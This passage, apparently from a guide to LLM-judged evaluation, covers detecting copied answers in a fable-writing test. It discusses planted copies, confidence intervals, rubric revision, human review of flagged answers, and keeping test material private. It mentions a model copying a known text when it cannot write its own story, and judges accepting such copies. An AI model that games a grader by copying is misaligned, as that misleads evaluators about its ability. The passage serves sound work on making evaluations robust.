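For 3 acceptances out of 20, the interval runs from 5% to 36%. Even if the judge accepted none of the 20 copies, the true rate could be as high as 16%. With 12 acceptances out of 80, also a rate of 15%, the interval narrows to 9% to 24%. The individual rows give very imprecise estimates, since 2 acceptances out of 5 is consistent with any rate from 12% to 77%.

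The comparison between the rubrics is much more certain, because the judge marked the same copies under both. If the three copies that still pass also passed before, 15 verdicts changed from "correct" to "incorrect" and none changed the other way. If the rubric made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all 15 going the same way would be about 1 in 16,000.

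The evaluator can also put the acceptance rate into the earlier formula for score inflation. If 10% of real answers are copies and humans would accept none of them, the original rubric inflates the score by about 9 points and the revised rubric by about 1.5 (between 0.5 and 3.6 given the interval).

This estimate becomes less reliable the more the planted copies differ from real ones. If a model writes the planted copies, it is better to use a different model from the judge, because GPT-4o's 32.7% suggests that a model recognises its own copies more easily. An evaluator who adjusts the rubric until the planted copies fail will also need a new set of copies to test the final version.

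### Failing, reviewing or reporting a flagged answer

Failing every flagged answer automatically takes little effort and is consistent, and it is reasonable when the answer is the fable word for word. But it also fails honest answers, such as one that quotes the fable's opening before telling a different story. When the rules allow some quotation, having a person review the flagged answers is fairer, provided there are few enough to read. If there are too many, the evaluator can leave the verdicts unchanged and report the flagged answers separately, so that readers can see how much of the score depends on them.

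In the fable test, suppose the judge accepts 120 of the 200 real answers. The copy screen flags 24 answers, 12 of which the judge accepted. Humans read those 12 and find that eight are copies and four are not.

| Treatment of flagged answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep the judge's verdicts | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Fail them all | 108 of 200 (54%) |
| Let humans decide on the 12 that the judge accepted | 112 of 200 (56%) |
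| Leave them out of the test | 108 of 176 (61%) |

Leaving out the flagged answers raises the score above the judge's original figure, because the judge had already failed half of them. It can also reward a model that copies when it can't produce a story of its own, since the questions it finds hardest are then dropped from the test. Counting flagged answers as failures is therefore more useful than leaving them out.

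Humans also need to check some accepted answers that the screen didn't flag. Otherwise the evaluator, like ETS, will know little about the copies the screen missed. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how content providers try to get AI search engines to cite them, recommends checking judges against a stratified human sample, which is drawn separately from different groups of answers, in this case the flagged and the unflagged.

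Suppose humans read 50 of the 108 unflagged answers that the judge accepted and find two reworded copies. At that rate, about four of the 108 would be copies, and removing them would lower the score from 56% to about 54%. The interval for 2 out of 50 runs from 1% to 13%, so the score could be between about 49% and 55%.

These markers need the fable beside each answer and an instruction to look for copying. It is better if they decide before seeing the screen's result. Fauss and colleagues found that the match ratio agreed best with their reviewers' decisions, but the reviewers had seen the matching runs highlighted, which may have influenced those decisions.

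The evaluator can then publish the scores under each treatment, the number of flagged answers, and the results on the planted answers. It is better to keep the planted answers private and replace them from time to time. After each update to Pearson's detector, online advice to test-takers changed and the detection rate fell again. Training a model on published examples of copying could cause a similar decline.
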